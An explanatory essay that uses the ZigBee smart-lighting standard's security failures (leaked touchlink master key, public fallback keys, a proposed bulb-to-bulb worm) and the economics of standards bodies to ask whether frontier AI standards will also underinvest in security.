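# Will AI standards neglect security because buyers do not reward it? The comparison with ZigBee

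## What does it mean for a standard to underinvest in security?

A standard is a written specification or set of requirements that someone can check a product or organisation against. Wi-Fi is a standard, and laptops and routers from firms that have never dealt with each other can connect because both follow it. ZigBee is a wireless standard for the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday devices that connect to a network, and manufacturers have built it into light bulbs, dimmer switches and smart meters. Many of those products carried certification, a formal finding that they met the standard, but researchers showed that attackers could still take them over. *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts* (Morgner and Benenson, 2018) attributes the weakness to the market, where buyers could not judge how secure a bulb was and so did not reward manufacturers for making it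 secure.

Companies and standards bodies are now writing standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If the explanation for ZigBee is right and the same conditions hold for AI, AI standards should also be weak on security. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and testing them requires stating the argument more exactly.

### Who writes standards, and why firms join in

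*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people broadly agree standards are important for frontier AI safety but often leave unclear what they mean by "standard". Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, distinguishes product standards from process standards. A product standard fixes the properties of a thing, such as a radio protocol or the dimensions of a shipping container. ZigBee is a product standard. A process standard describes how an organisation should work. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, sets requirements for managing information security, and organisations in nearly 160 countries hold certificates for it. For AI safety, Cihon suggested a process standard under which researchers would complete a safety checklist before starting a project.

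Standards bodies come in several kinds. ISO and IEC, two international organisations in which national bodies vote, run a joint committee for information technology. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, produced the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards. The ZigBee Alliance was a non-profit industry group with more than 400 member companies. Most of these bodies' standards are formally voluntary, but governments can cite them in regulations or require them in purchases, and large firms can impose them on suppliers.

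Taking part costs a firm membership fees and its engineers' time. Morgner and Benenson, drawing on the business literature, give three reasons to do it anyway:

- Members share the risk that a new technology will flop, and a firm whose own technique goes into the standard gains allies who might otherwise have built a rival to it.
- Members learn from one another and can keep an eye on what competitors know. Philips, for instance, contributed its own method for joining a bulb to a ZigBee network.
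- A common standard opens markets. A small company that makes nothing but wireless dimmers can sell them to everyone who owns compatible bulbs.

Security is not on that list, so it has to be fitted into a project that firms took up for other reasons. Mandalari and Stocker point out in *Security and Privacy Challenges in Standardized IoT Systems* that widely deployed products can inherit a flaw in standardised requirements. A committee's bad decision can therefore affect the customers of every manufacturer that follows the standard, not just those of one manufacturer.

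### Security, safety and underinvestment

Security means protecting a system, its data and its users from attackers, while safety means preventing harm caused by the system's own behaviour or by its misuse. For example, a washing machine is unsafe if it floods the kitchen and insecure if a stranger can switch it on over the internet.

Safety and security make different demands on a manufacturer. Kleinhans (2017), in *Internet of Insecure Things*, observes that makers of household appliances have decades of experience with physical safety, where they can answer most questions before the product ships, such as whether the motor is powerful enough or the power cord meets its specification. Security questions do not stay settled, because attackers keep looking for new ways in. Version 1.1.0 of OpenSSL, an encryption library used in many products, came out in August 2016, and its developers had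 issued six security updates by the end of the following May. A device that was secure when it left the factory in summer could well have been compromised by spring. Somebody has to pay for updates after the sale, possibly for a decade or more.

Underinvestment means spending less on security than the total harm avoided, to buyers and everyone else, would justify. A standard with weak security may therefore invest the right amount if an attack would do almost no damage. In *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services*, a study commissioned by the Internet Society, McFadden, Wood and colleagues (2019) think that manufacturers are likely to underinvest, but warn that the benefits lost through some mandatory minimum requirements could exceed what those requirements save.

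### The argument in four premises

Morgner and Benenson do not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Buyers cannot judge the security of a product, so they do not pay for it.
2. Firms therefore skimp on security and put their money into features and an early launch.
3. The same firms control the body that writes the standard.
4. Firms that would skimp on their own products also approve a weak standard, so the standard is weak.

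The fourth premise needs support beyond the other three. A firm that will not pay for security alone, for fear that a cheaper rival will undercut it, might welcome a rule that makes every rival pay too. DuPont did something similar, according to Cihon. After American regulation restricted its ozone-depleting chemicals, it lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits. The fourth premise therefore holds only if something stops the members of a standards body from agreeing to such a rule for security. In a young market the likely obstacle is competition between standards, because a demanding specification may lead adopters to join a different alliance even though it burdens them all equally.

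### Why software markets reward speed first

The economics behind the first two premises is older than ZigBee. In *Security Economics*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, describes visits to Berkeley to work with the economist Hal Varian and a first workshop on security economics in June 2002. Some people date the field to a talk Anderson gave in December 2001, but he calls the story more complex.

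The thesis of the 2001 paper was that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does, and one of the early cases came from banking. In the United States, a bank had to refund a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. One might expect the British banks to have saved money. As Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, tell it, they spent more on security than the American banks and suffered more fraud, because staff who knew that complaints would go nowhere grew careless. (The case is also a warning about the word "underinvestment": a large security budget can buy little protection if the people spending it do not bear the losses.)

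Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* starts from three features of the software market. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The first copy may cost millions to make, while further copies cost almost nothing. Users also find it expensive to switch products. These features push the market towards one or two dominant firms, so it is extremely important to enter early. A company that ships a flawed product now and fixes it two versions later can beat one that ships a sound product next year, and Anderson considers the first company's behaviour perfectly rational.

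Compatibility also discourages security, because a platform wins by attracting other firms that build things for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Microsoft won this way when software developers wrote for the PC first and the Mac later, if at all. Anderson argues that Windows 95 and 98 had weak protections because mandatory security would have made the platform less valuable to the developers Microsoft most needed to attract. According to Anderson and Moore, a vendor that has captured its market then adds heavy security to lock customers in.

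The second premise can hold to some degree even where buyers understand security and the first premise fails. Someone who knew that Windows was insecure might still have chosen it in 1998 because it ran the software they wanted. This possibility matters for any market whose customers are better informed than the average buyer of light bulbs.

### Lemons and externalities

The first premise rests on information asymmetry, where the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer cannot judge it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic treatment and uses second-hand cars as its example. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good but buyers do not, so buyers offer about $2,000, the average value. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come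 to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

In Akerlof's own model, no cars sell at all. Car quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, whose average quality is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so nobody buys.

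The comparison with used cars is loose, because connected devices still sell and only the secure versions disappear from the market. Software also differs from used cars because, as Anderson and Moore note, in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its product is. The effect on buyers is much the same, since they still have no reason to pay extra for a claim that nobody can check.

An externality, by contrast, is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, as with air pollution. Buyers may see the quality of the product and still not pay for it, because the harm falls on somebody else. In Varian's example, which Anderson repeats, criminals take over thousands of ordinary computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer owner might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop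 it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Kleinhans finds both failures in the market for smart devices.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a security feature adds $1 to the cost of each device. Over the life of the device, it saves the buyer $1.50 in expected losses and saves outsiders $4. The feature avoids $5.50 of harm for $1, so it is well worth having. Let *q* be the share of buyers who can recognise it. Those buyers will pay $1.50 more for a device with the feature and the rest will pay nothing more, so the average premium is 1.50*q*. Firms add the feature only if 1.50*q* is greater than 1, so *q* must exceed two thirds. If only half of buyers can recognise the feature, the premium averages 75 cents and firms leave it out.

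(The sum assumes a single design for every device, as a common standard tends to produce. A firm that could cheaply sell a separate secure model might serve the informed buyers however few they were.)

If the feature instead saves the buyer only 50 cents, nobody will pay the dollar it costs, even if every buyer recognises it. Firms will never add it, though it would save society $4.50 of harm, a net gain of $3.50 after the cost of the feature.

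In general, if the feature costs *c*, saves the buyer *b* and saves outsiders *e*, it is worth having when *b* + *e* > *c*, but firms left to the market add it only when *qb* > *c*. A label that tells buyers which devices are secure raises *q*, at best to 1, but does not make firms take *e* into account. Labels can therefore solve the lemons problem but not an externality. In the first version of the example, a good label is enough only because the buyer's own saving exceeds the cost. If the feature cost $2 per device, the label would fail there too, with $5.50 of harm still at stake.

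Labels also have to be accurate, and the people who issue them have their own incentives. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Benjamin Edelman in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. Dubious companies had more reason to buy the certificate. Algebra also can't settle whether buyers who can see good security will pay for it, so that has to be tested by experiment.

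### From light bulbs to AI

Morgner and Benenson's paper covers ZigBee and a few other IoT standards but does not discuss AI. A search found no publication that applies the ZigBee case to AI standards. The comparison is therefore an extrapolation, and each of its premises needs its own support.

Part of this reasoning also appears in the AI literature, in a report by Cihon that does not cite Morgner and Benenson. The report separates "network" standards from "enforced" ones. Firms keep to a network standard without being policed, because once everyone uses the same radio protocol, no firm gains by leaving it. An enforced standard addresses a harm to outsiders, so each firm is tempted to cheat and some institution has to check compliance. A specification like ZigBee's contains requirements of both kinds, and the market can be relied on only for the network kind. Cihon expected the same split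 in AI, where companies would readily develop product standards for the sake of compatibility, but market forces would not be enough to get them to adopt standards for fundamental research, which is far removed from product sales.

Cihon also gives some reason for optimism. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, addresses a clear externality, and the full process can cost a firm more than $100,000 per facility. Yet it had more than 360,000 certifications by 2017, partly because certified firms gained standing with regulators. So the "never" in the worked example holds only while nobody outside the market applies pressure. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) is more optimistic. It cites the record of standards in governing earlier digital technologies, and argues that voluntary standards, developed through open processes with many kinds of participants, are the most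 promising "second-best" way to govern AI when the ideal way is out of reach. ZigBee counts against that view, though how much depends on what went wrong with it.

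## How could attackers take over certified ZigBee devices?

ZigBee's encryption is good, but researchers took over certified light bulbs between 2015 and 2017 without breaking it. They either obtained the network's key, usually while a new device was joining, or sent commands that required no key.

### One key for the whole network

Devices in a ZigBee network form a mesh, passing messages along for one another. A command from a hub in the living room can reach a bulb in the attic through the bulbs in between. Each network has its own *network key*, a 128-bit number that all its devices hold. They use it with AES-CCM, a method that keeps outsiders from reading messages and lets the receiver reject any that outsiders have forged or altered. Each message also carries a counter, which lets devices reject a recording of an old command. *Security Analysis of Zigbee* (Fan, Susan and colleagues,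 2017) reports that a smart plug did nothing when a recording of its switching command was played back.

The arrangement is simple, but it gives a cheap bulb the same key as the front-door lock. Anyone who obtains the key from one device can read the traffic of the whole network and send commands to everything on it. (Two devices can add a private key of their own, as a lock and a garage-door opener might, but the basic design does not depend on it.)

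The difficulty comes when a new bulb joins the network. The bulb doesn't have the network key yet, so the hub has to send it by radio. To do that safely, the hub must encrypt the network key with another key that the bulb already holds. This joining procedure is called commissioning. *ZigBee Exploited* (Zillner, 2015) quotes the specification's statement that the whole architecture depends on "trust in the secure initialisation and installation of keying material".

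An early version of ZigBee sent the network key unencrypted. *Insecure to the Touch* (Morgner, Mattejat and colleagues, 2017) reports that the researcher Joshua Wright exposed this and that the 2012 specification addressed it. ZigBee's designers still needed a key that a bulb from one company and a hub from another could both hold before they had ever communicated. They mostly solved this by putting the same key into every product.

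### Joining with a key that everyone knows

Devices could join a ZigBee network in two ways. In the older one, classical commissioning, the user opened the network to new devices, typically through a phone app, and the hub sent the network key to the device that requested it.

The details depended on the application profile, a set of ZigBee requirements for one kind of product. Under the home automation profile, which covered products such as door locks and heating, the hub encrypted the network key with a default key whenever it had no special key for a device joining the network. The default key appears in the public specification, so Zillner considers this no safer than sending the network key unencrypted.

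ZigBee Light Link, the 2012 profile for connected lighting, used a secret key for classical commissioning, but attackers could bypass it. Manufacturers received the key under a non-disclosure agreement, and as of 2018 nobody had leaked it. However, if decryption with the secret key failed, a Light Link device had to try the public key. An attacker could therefore interfere with the first attempt until the devices fell back on the public key.

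Zillner, who worked for the security firm Cognosec and presented the research with Sebastian Strobl, tested a home automation system, a lighting system and a door lock. All three exposed the network key during pairing. Pairing is brief, but an attacker does not have to wait for the owner to add a new device. Radio interference is enough to make a smart lock stop responding, and most people will then pair it again, which exposes the key.

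Removing an intruder was even harder, because the home automation system had no way to change its network key, and Zillner saw no automatic change in eleven months. In the lighting system, bulbs accepted reset commands from outside their network and then joined the first available one.

For lighting, certification required devices to include the public key, so a manufacturer that left out this fallback would have made a safer device but failed to meet the profile. Zillner's own evidence therefore doesn't support his favorable view of the standard. He calls its security features "very strong and robust" and attributes the main risk to implementation, noting that vendors had built only the minimum that certification required.

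The problem persisted after it was publicized. Almost two years later, Fan and colleagues eavesdropped as a door sensor and a smart plug joined a Samsung SmartThings hub's network, and used the same publicly known key to recover the network key.

### Touchlink

The second way of joining, touchlink commissioning, came from Philips and did not require a phone or hub. The user holds a remote control close to a bulb. The remote broadcasts a request to nearby devices, the bulbs respond, and the chosen bulb can blink to show that it was selected. The remote then sends it the encrypted network key. Every certified Light Link product had to support this procedure.

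A remote and a new bulb are not yet on the same network, so they share no network key. Touchlink therefore uses inter-PAN frames, a type of message that is not encrypted and carries no proof of who sent it. ZigBee's designers introduced these frames in 2008 for smart metering, so that a meter could send prices to a cheap device such as a fridge-magnet display. The metering specification describes the exchange as "limited, insecure, and possibly anonymous". That is tolerable for electricity prices, but in touchlink the same kind of message can make a bulb erase its settings or move to another radio channel.

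The designers relied on distance to keep strangers from sending such commands. A bulb is meant to accept them only from a sender within a metre or two, and it estimates distance from signal strength. But a powerful transmitter across the street can produce as strong a signal as a weak one nearby, and the bulb cannot distinguish between them.

A master key, identical in every certified Light Link product, gave the network key some protection on its way to the bulb. Manufacturers received the master key under a non-disclosure agreement. The protection would last only as long as all of them kept the key secret, along with anyone who might extract it from a product bought in a shop. The master key appeared on Twitter in March 2015, a leak that Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues call unsurprising in *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017).

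Morgner and colleagues tested four certified lighting systems on a sports ground with a clear line of sight, using a laptop and a programmable radio. They first measured how close to a bulb a remote or hub normally had to be, then how far away an attacker could stand and still make the bulb blink. The table gives their results, where "bug" means a fault in the distance check that Ronen and colleagues had found in the Philips bulbs.

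| System | Normal range | Attack range | Attack range with the bug | Longest blinking from one command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips Hue | 1.8 m | 36 m | already patched | 18 h 12 min |
| Osram Lightify | 1.6 m | 15 m | over 190 m | 9 h 13 min |
| GE Link | 1.8 m | 28 m | over 190 m | 9 h 7 min |
| IKEA Trådfri | 1.5 m | over 190 m | over 190 m | 1 min |

The team could not measure beyond 190 metres at the test site. They worked outdoors because buildings differ too much for a general result. Walls would change these figures, but a range of 15 metres is enough to reach a living room from the pavement.

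Without any key, the researchers could make all four brands of bulb blink, reset them, or cut them off from their owner's network, so these attacks did not depend on the leak. Morgner, Mattejat and Benenson (2016) had already concluded from earlier tests, in *All Your Bulbs Are Belong to Us*, that the lights were insecure even while the master key was still secret. To regain control of one Osram model, the owner had to switch it on for three seconds and off for five, five times over.

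The leaked key made things worse because it let the researchers move bulbs into their own network and control them there. It also let them recover a network key by listening while the owner used touchlink, from 42 metres away with the IKEA system and 130 metres with Philips Hue. They could not test this second attack on the Osram and GE systems, which gave customers no way to start touchlink. Those bulbs still listened for touchlink commands, however, so owners could be attacked through a feature they had never heard of. Certification added to this risk because a bulb could not pass without including touchlink.

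Flickering lights are a nuisance, and a danger for people with photosensitive epilepsy, but theft of the shared network key is a greater worry. Morgner and colleagues argue that an attacker could use one touchlink bulb to obtain the key that also protects a burglar alarm. They tested only lights and based this conclusion on the specifications. They also acknowledge that the ZigBee 3.0 specifications include a warning against using touchlink to add devices to a network with a central key manager, so the theft may fail on such networks if manufacturers heed the warning.

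### A worm that could spread from bulb to bulb

The work by Ronen and colleagues attracted far more attention because it suggested that an attack could spread by itself. The researchers needed a way to capture a lamp from a distance with ordinary equipment and a way to replace its software.

A bug in the distance check let any standard ZigBee transmitter reset a Philips Hue lamp from far away. The bug was in software that the chipmaker Atmel supplied for the lamps. Researchers took over lamps in a university building from a car about 50 metres away, and the reset alone worked from more than 150 metres. They then flew the equipment on a drone towards an office building in Beer Sheva, Israel, where they had installed five lamps. The resets began at about 350 metres, and by the time the drone hovered outside, the lamps were signalling SOS in Morse code.

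Replacing the software was harder. A Hue lamp accepted an update only if it was encrypted and authenticated with the right key, but all lamps of the same model shared one key. Ronen and colleagues recovered that key by measuring tiny changes in a chip's power consumption while it checked an update, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. They could then write software that every lamp of that model would accept as coming from Philips.

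Together these abilities would let an infected lamp capture its neighbours and infect them in turn. The researchers thought a working worm was too dangerous to build, so they tested the parts separately on their own lamps. They changed only the version name in the lamps' software, to "IrradiateHue".

How many lamps would a city need for an infection to spread across it? Draw a circle around each lamp with a radius of half the distance over which one lamp can infect another. Two lamps can infect each other when their circles overlap. For lamps scattered at random, mathematicians have found that one connected cluster suddenly spans the whole area once the circles' areas add up to about 1.128 times the area of the city. If *A* is the city's area and *D* the distance over which infection can pass, the critical number of lamps is

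*N* = 1.128*A* / π(*D*/2)²

For Paris, with an area of 105 square kilometres and an assumed *D* of 100 metres, the formula gives about 15,000 lamps. *IoT Goes Nuclear* says the city had almost certainly passed that number. But the result depends heavily on *D*, and Philips engineers said the range in a dense city could be less than 30 metres. At 30 metres the formula gives about 168,000 lamps, and it is much less clear that Paris had that many. The formula also ignores clustering, since real homes often have several lamps.

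The team told Philips and Atmel in July 2016, and in October Philips released a first update that cut the range of the attack to a metre or less. In November, the week the press reported the story, the ZigBee Alliance published *The Alliance Statement on Security*. The Alliance blamed a software bug from one chip supplier, said that the supplier's customers had received the fix, and concluded, "No changes to the Zigbee standard are warranted." Ronen and colleagues disagreed, writing that the main problem was "the insecure design of the ZLL [ZigBee Light Link] standard itself".

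The Alliance was partly right about the worm. Light Link specified a distance check, but Atmel's software implemented it incorrectly. Philips chose to give every lamp of a model the same update key. ZigBee's specification for updates suggested public-key signatures, which are safer because a key taken from a lamp can check an update but not forge one. Lighting manufacturers were free to ignore this suggestion.

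The rest of the Alliance's case is weaker. The bug involved a value that the standard forbids, and Ronen and colleagues note that certification tests would have caught it if they had included forbidden values. Six months after the statement, Morgner and colleagues reported the same bug to Osram and GE, so either the fix had not reached those bulbs or the fault was not confined to one supplier. IKEA denied having that exact bug but confirmed that its bulbs mishandled malformed messages, with the same effect. The Osram and GE bulbs also accepted commands from strangers 15 and 28 metres away when the team did not use the bug, so touchlink needed to change regardless of Atmel's mistake.

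### What ZigBee 3.0 repaired and what it kept

By then the Alliance had revised the standard. It ratified ZigBee 3.0 in December 2015 and published it a year later, merging most of the separate profiles into one. Classical commissioning became "EZ-mode", which every ZigBee 3.0 device must support. A device enters EZ-mode only after the user acts, such as by pressing a button, and stays in it for three minutes unless the user extends the time.

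ZigBee 3.0 also provided for install codes, which are unique codes printed on each device that the owner scans or types into an app. The hub derives a key from the install code to encrypt the network key, so an eavesdropper who has only the publicly known key can't decrypt it. Morgner and Benenson judge that the changes to classical commissioning mainly contained the attacks that Zillner and Strobl had demonstrated.

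Install codes were only one of three methods for joining a network. Fan and colleagues wrote that ZigBee 3.0 had removed joining with the public key, but Morgner and colleagues, who analysed the published specifications, list it as still available. In networks without a central key manager, devices used a secret key shared by all manufacturers, which might leak as the master key had. Morgner and colleagues consider install codes the only method that is safe in the long run against a nearby attacker, but admit that they are inconvenient. If a hub breaks, its owner may have to climb a ladder to read the code on every ceiling bulb.

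ZigBee 3.0 also kept touchlink, making it optional but changing neither the procedure nor the leaked master key. A new key would have shut existing Light Link products out of ZigBee 3.0 networks, and it could have leaked too. The specifications covered door locks and burglar alarms but gave manufacturers no guidance on which products should omit touchlink. Ubisys, the only company selling ZigBee 3.0 products in March 2017, had left it out.

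The Alliance was more forthcoming about touchlink than about the worm. Its representatives told Morgner and colleagues that their analysis was accurate and complete. Morgner, Mattejat and Benenson published a written comment from the Alliance on their page *ZigBee Security Research*. In it, the Alliance said that security always has to be balanced against ease of use, and that a light bulb doesn't even have a button. It acknowledged that touchlink's vulnerabilities could put larger systems at risk, and proposed that the product's own software limit touchlink, for example to the first few minutes after somebody switches the light on.

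The researchers doubted that this would help much. If an attacker jams a lamp's radio, its owner will probably switch the lamp off and on again, which opens the window at a time the attacker chooses. The researchers also noted that the recommendation was not in the specifications, so it was unclear how manufacturers were supposed to learn of it.

Each manufacturer decided for itself what to do. Osram announced an update for July 2017 that fixed the distance bug and limited touchlink to factory-new bulbs, or to bulbs that the owner had switched on and off in a set pattern. IKEA replied that most of the issues came from the ZigBee standard, and was working on a patch for the rest. Philips replied that it used touchlink only in products for the home. The attacks that did not rely on the distance bug still worked on its lamps that July. GE only confirmed that it had received the reports. Osram's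 update shows that a company could greatly reduce the danger without waiting for a new standard.

### Later versions

The Alliance, now called the Connectivity Standards Alliance, made a more fundamental fix in 2023. Its announcement, *Zigbee PRO 2023 Improves Overall Security While Simplifying Experience*, lists Dynamic Link Key among the main security changes. As the chipmaker Silicon Labs explains in *Introduction to Zigbee R23*, two devices use elliptic-curve cryptography to negotiate their own key. Each device combines public information sent by the other with a secret that it never transmits. Both arrive at the same key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the messages. This deals with the original problem in commissioning, because the devices no longer need to protect the network key with a key that thousands of other products also contain.

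Zigbee 4.0 followed in November 2025 and includes Dynamic Link Key. CE Pro's *Zigbee Enters the Long-Range Game with 4.0 and Suzi Launches* describes further additions, such as better protection against replayed messages and a restricted mode that helps prevent unauthorised network changes.

The new version is also fully backward compatible with ZigBee 3.0, and the Connectivity Standards Alliance counts more than a billion ZigBee devices already in use. Older products limit what the repair can achieve. According to NXP's developer guide, *Zigbee PRO 2023 dynamic link key negotiation*, a device that has joined a network must use the new method to renew its link key if both the device and the hub support it. A hub bought in 2026 cannot use this method with a bulb from 2018 that was never updated to support it. If that bulb came with touchlink switched on, it also still contains the master key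 leaked on Twitter, unless an update has since turned touchlink off.

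## Why did the ZigBee Alliance accept weak security?

The ZigBee Alliance had the expertise to make ZigBee Light Link more secure. By June 2008, nearly four years before the lighting standard appeared, the Alliance already had an electricity metering standard in which every device carried its own digital certificate. Morgner and Benenson blame the weaknesses on the priorities of the companies that wrote the lighting standard, and ultimately on the consumers those companies hoped to sell to.

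### The race for partners and customers

A lighting standard is more attractive if other companies, which economists call complementors, make dimmers, switches and sensors for it. According to Morgner and Benenson, an alliance that wants its standard to dominate the market has to attract both complementors and consumers, which uses most of its resources and leaves only the rest for security. Security also requires slow testing, which delays the launch, and it can make complementary products harder to build.

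Work on Light Link began in 2010, with contributions from Philips, Osram, GE and others. The designers wanted a joining procedure simple enough for households, so they left out the Trust Center, the device that manages keys for the whole network in other versions of ZigBee, and relied on secrets shared among manufacturers. The plan worked commercially. In July 2013 The Connected Lighting Alliance, a non-profit that promotes compatible wireless lighting, endorsed Light Link after studying several open standards. Morgner and Benenson credit that endorsement with much of the standard's success.

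Bad publicity might have cost vendors enough to justify stronger security, but Morgner and Benenson saw no sign that it did. Researchers had been publishing flaws in connected lights almost since the products went on sale, yet neither the technology nor its vendors lost their appeal. They also cite earlier studies which found that companies tend to survive data breaches, although the short-term damage can be significant. However, they give no sales figures for lighting, so their claim that connected lights kept their appeal rests on their own impression.

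A shopper who looked into ZigBee would have learned that it used AES-CCM, a respected encryption method, but could not have told that the keys were badly protected. The 2018 paper says that consumers are "unwilling" to pay for what they cannot assess. Morgner's doctoral thesis, *Security and Privacy in the Internet of Things*, says that they are "not able to reward" security. The second wording is more hopeful, because better information could help people who would pay for security if they recognised it.

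Morgner and Benenson had no connection with the Alliance. They worked from public documents, their own inspections of certified products, and discussions with Alliance officials and members. They do not list minutes or voting records among their sources, so the economic motive is an inference from the finished design. The inference is reasonable, but other motives could have produced the same design.

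### Who could approve a specification

In 2018 the Alliance offered three levels of membership. Adopters paid $4,000 a year and received the final specifications and access to some group events. Participants paid $9,900 and could also join working groups and propose specifications. Only promoters, who paid $55,000, could give a specification final approval.

The promoter's fee had risen by more than a third from the $40,000 reported in ADTmag's *ZigBee Alliance Opens Membership to Adopter Class* (2005), while the participant's fee had barely changed from $9,500. The participant's fee then doubled to $20,000 in July 2021, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Impact the Future of the IoT*, which lists a fee of $7,000 for adopters.

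The Alliance created the adopter level for companies that had not wanted to be "right in the middle of things", as its chairman, Bob Heile, put it. A small maker of wireless dimmers might be one such company. Adopters could neither propose a weak design nor vote for one, which complicates the argument about complementors. If complementors influenced the standard towards simplicity, they did so only because the promoters guessed that a simple standard would attract them.

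Voting rights support the premise that the firms selling the products controlled the standards body. Fifty-five thousand dollars a year is little for a large electronics company but a serious expense for a consumer association or a university laboratory. Morgner and Benenson looked for academic contributors in the specifications of several IoT standards and found them only in Bluetooth 5.0, which credits the University of Bonn. They assume that the manufacturers employed experienced security engineers, but they worry that such engineers know the company's business goals too well to insist on strong protection.

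### Was the Hue lock-out a second phase?

Morgner and Benenson think Light Link fits the two phases that Anderson and Moore described, neglect of security followed by lock-in. They think Philips tried to lock customers in in December 2015. CIO's *Philips Hue users outraged after firmware update blocks third-party lightbulbs* reports that version 1.11 of the software for the Hue bridge, the hub that controls the lights, stopped owners from adding bulbs that Philips had not tested. Until then, bulbs from GE, Cree and Osram had worked with the bridge. Bulbs that were already connected kept working, but owners who reset the bridge could not reconnect them.

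Philips gave another reason for blocking other brands' lights. It said in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Philips backtracks on Hue Bridge software update after Internet backlash* (2015) that untested lights were making Hue harder to use and new features harder to add. Many customers complained, and Philips reversed the decision within days. It had "underestimated the impact", according to the forum post quoted in The Next Web's *Philips backtracks on decision to block third party lights*.

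Philips's block on unapproved products is weak evidence for a second phase of lock-in. Morgner and Benenson only presume that Philips meant to lock customers in, and they say the block can be seen as a security feature because it limited access to approved products. The block did not stop strangers from using touchlink, and it was one company's decision. In the same month, the Alliance ratified ZigBee 3.0, with install codes and merged profiles. These changes made the standard both more secure and more open, which is hard to reconcile with a lock-in phase.

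The customers' reaction is better evidence that buyers do not reward security. Owners noticed immediately when a bulb would not connect, and they made Philips back down. The master key had leaked nine months earlier, but owners could not see that fault, and the Alliance kept using the key in ZigBee 3.0.

### Specifications without an attacker

An attacker model describes who might attack a system, what they can do, and what must be protected from them. Morgner and Benenson quote the security researcher Virgil Gligor, who said that a system with no defined adversary "cannot possibly be insecure; it can only be astonishing". They found no attacker model or defined security goals in the specifications of ZigBee Light Link, ZigBee 3.0, Bluetooth 5.0 or LoRaWAN, a long-range radio standard for connected devices.

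To write an attacker model for touchlink, the designers would have had to say whether an attacker might own a powerful transmitter, or buy a bulb and take it apart. They could have answered both questions without advanced cryptography, and either answer would have exposed a basic flaw in the design before any product went on sale.

The race to market does not explain this omission well. Light Link took more than two years to develop, and Morgner and Benenson argue that defining a security model would not have added significantly to that. Habit could explain the omission equally well, especially since three separate industry groups made the same one. Morgner and Benenson do not report checking any standard with strong security, so their review cannot show that the lack of an attacker model causes weak security.

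### Four standards from the same alliance

The Alliance also wrote standards for other kinds of buyers, which allows a rough test of whether consumers were the cause of the weak security. If they were, the standards for professional buyers should have had stronger security.

| Standard | Intended buyers | Protection for keys | Known pressure for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Link | Households | Secrets shared by all manufacturers, with a publicly known fallback key | None found |
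| Building Automation | Businesses | A Trust Center that manages keys | None found |
| Smart Energy | Electricity utilities | A unique code and a certificate in each device | Utilities, US government bodies and a security supplier |
| Matter | Households | Certificates and managed key distribution | None found |

ZigBee Building Automation, which covered connected lighting in offices and factories, offered the full joining procedure with a Trust Center. Morgner and Benenson treat the contrast with Light Link as evidence that the Alliance gave households weaker protection to make joining easier. But a Trust Center helps only if it has a separate key for each new device. The home automation profile also used a hub to hand out keys, and it fell back on a publicly known key.

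By 2018, no certified products followed the Building Automation standard. Manufacturers may have avoided it because the security was a burden, or businesses may have seen no need for ZigBee lighting designed for them. Companies could install the consumer version instead, and Morgner and Benenson mention an industrial use of Philips Hue to control workflows. Without certified products, the standard provides little evidence about whether business buyers reward security.

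Smart Energy is a much better comparison, because manufacturers did build it and its security was far stronger. Silicon Labs' *Zigbee Smart Energy (ZSE) Security* describes how a device joins the network. The manufacturer puts a unique installation code and a certificate into each device. Whoever sets up the network gives the code to the Trust Center by some route other than the ZigBee radio, and the device and the Trust Center both derive a key from it. The device uses that key to join. The two then check each other's certificates and negotiate a new key, which replaces the first.

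An attacker who extracts the secrets from one such device therefore does not obtain the secrets of every other device, unlike when the Light Link master key leaked. Smart Energy devices must also support public-key signatures for checking software updates. That requirement would have blocked the step in the light-bulb worm that relied on all lamps of the same model sharing one update key.

The Alliance kept strengthening the Smart Energy standard. The first version used cryptography about as strong as an 80-bit key, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended 128 bits for devices deployed after 2010. Version 1.2 added a 128-bit option.

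The buyers of metering equipment were utilities, which organised themselves and wrote down what they wanted, something householders buying light bulbs never did as a group. The UCA International Users Group's *UtilityAMI 2008 Home Area Network System Requirements Specification* (2008) set out the utilities' requirements for networks linking meters to household devices. Of its 24 main authors, 23 worked for utilities, and representatives of 12 utilities ratified it unanimously in March 2008.

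Government also helped write requirements. A task force with representatives from 11 utilities, the US Department of Energy and equipment vendors wrote security requirements for smart metering between May and December 2008, according to Route Fifty's *Security requirements defined for smart electrical meters* (2009). PowerPulse's *ZigBee, HomePlug Alliances Preview Future Direction Of Smart Energy HAN Standard* reports that utilities and regulators helped write the market requirements for an enhanced version of Smart Energy.

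The task force's security requirements came too late to be the reason that the Alliance chose certificates. Jim Alfred of Certicom, a cryptography company, was already describing the certificates for Smart Energy devices in a June 2008 interview, *Why is security an important issue in smart metering?* (Alfred and Sinclair, 2008), six months before the task force finished the requirements. Pressure from the utilities is a likelier reason, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

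Certicom had its own reason to favour strong security, because stricter requirements meant more sales for it. It had worked with the Alliance since 2002 and, as security editor, had specified the cryptographic protocols in ZigBee's security architecture. It then became the only approved issuer of certificates for the first generation of Smart Energy, and manufacturers had to pay for them.

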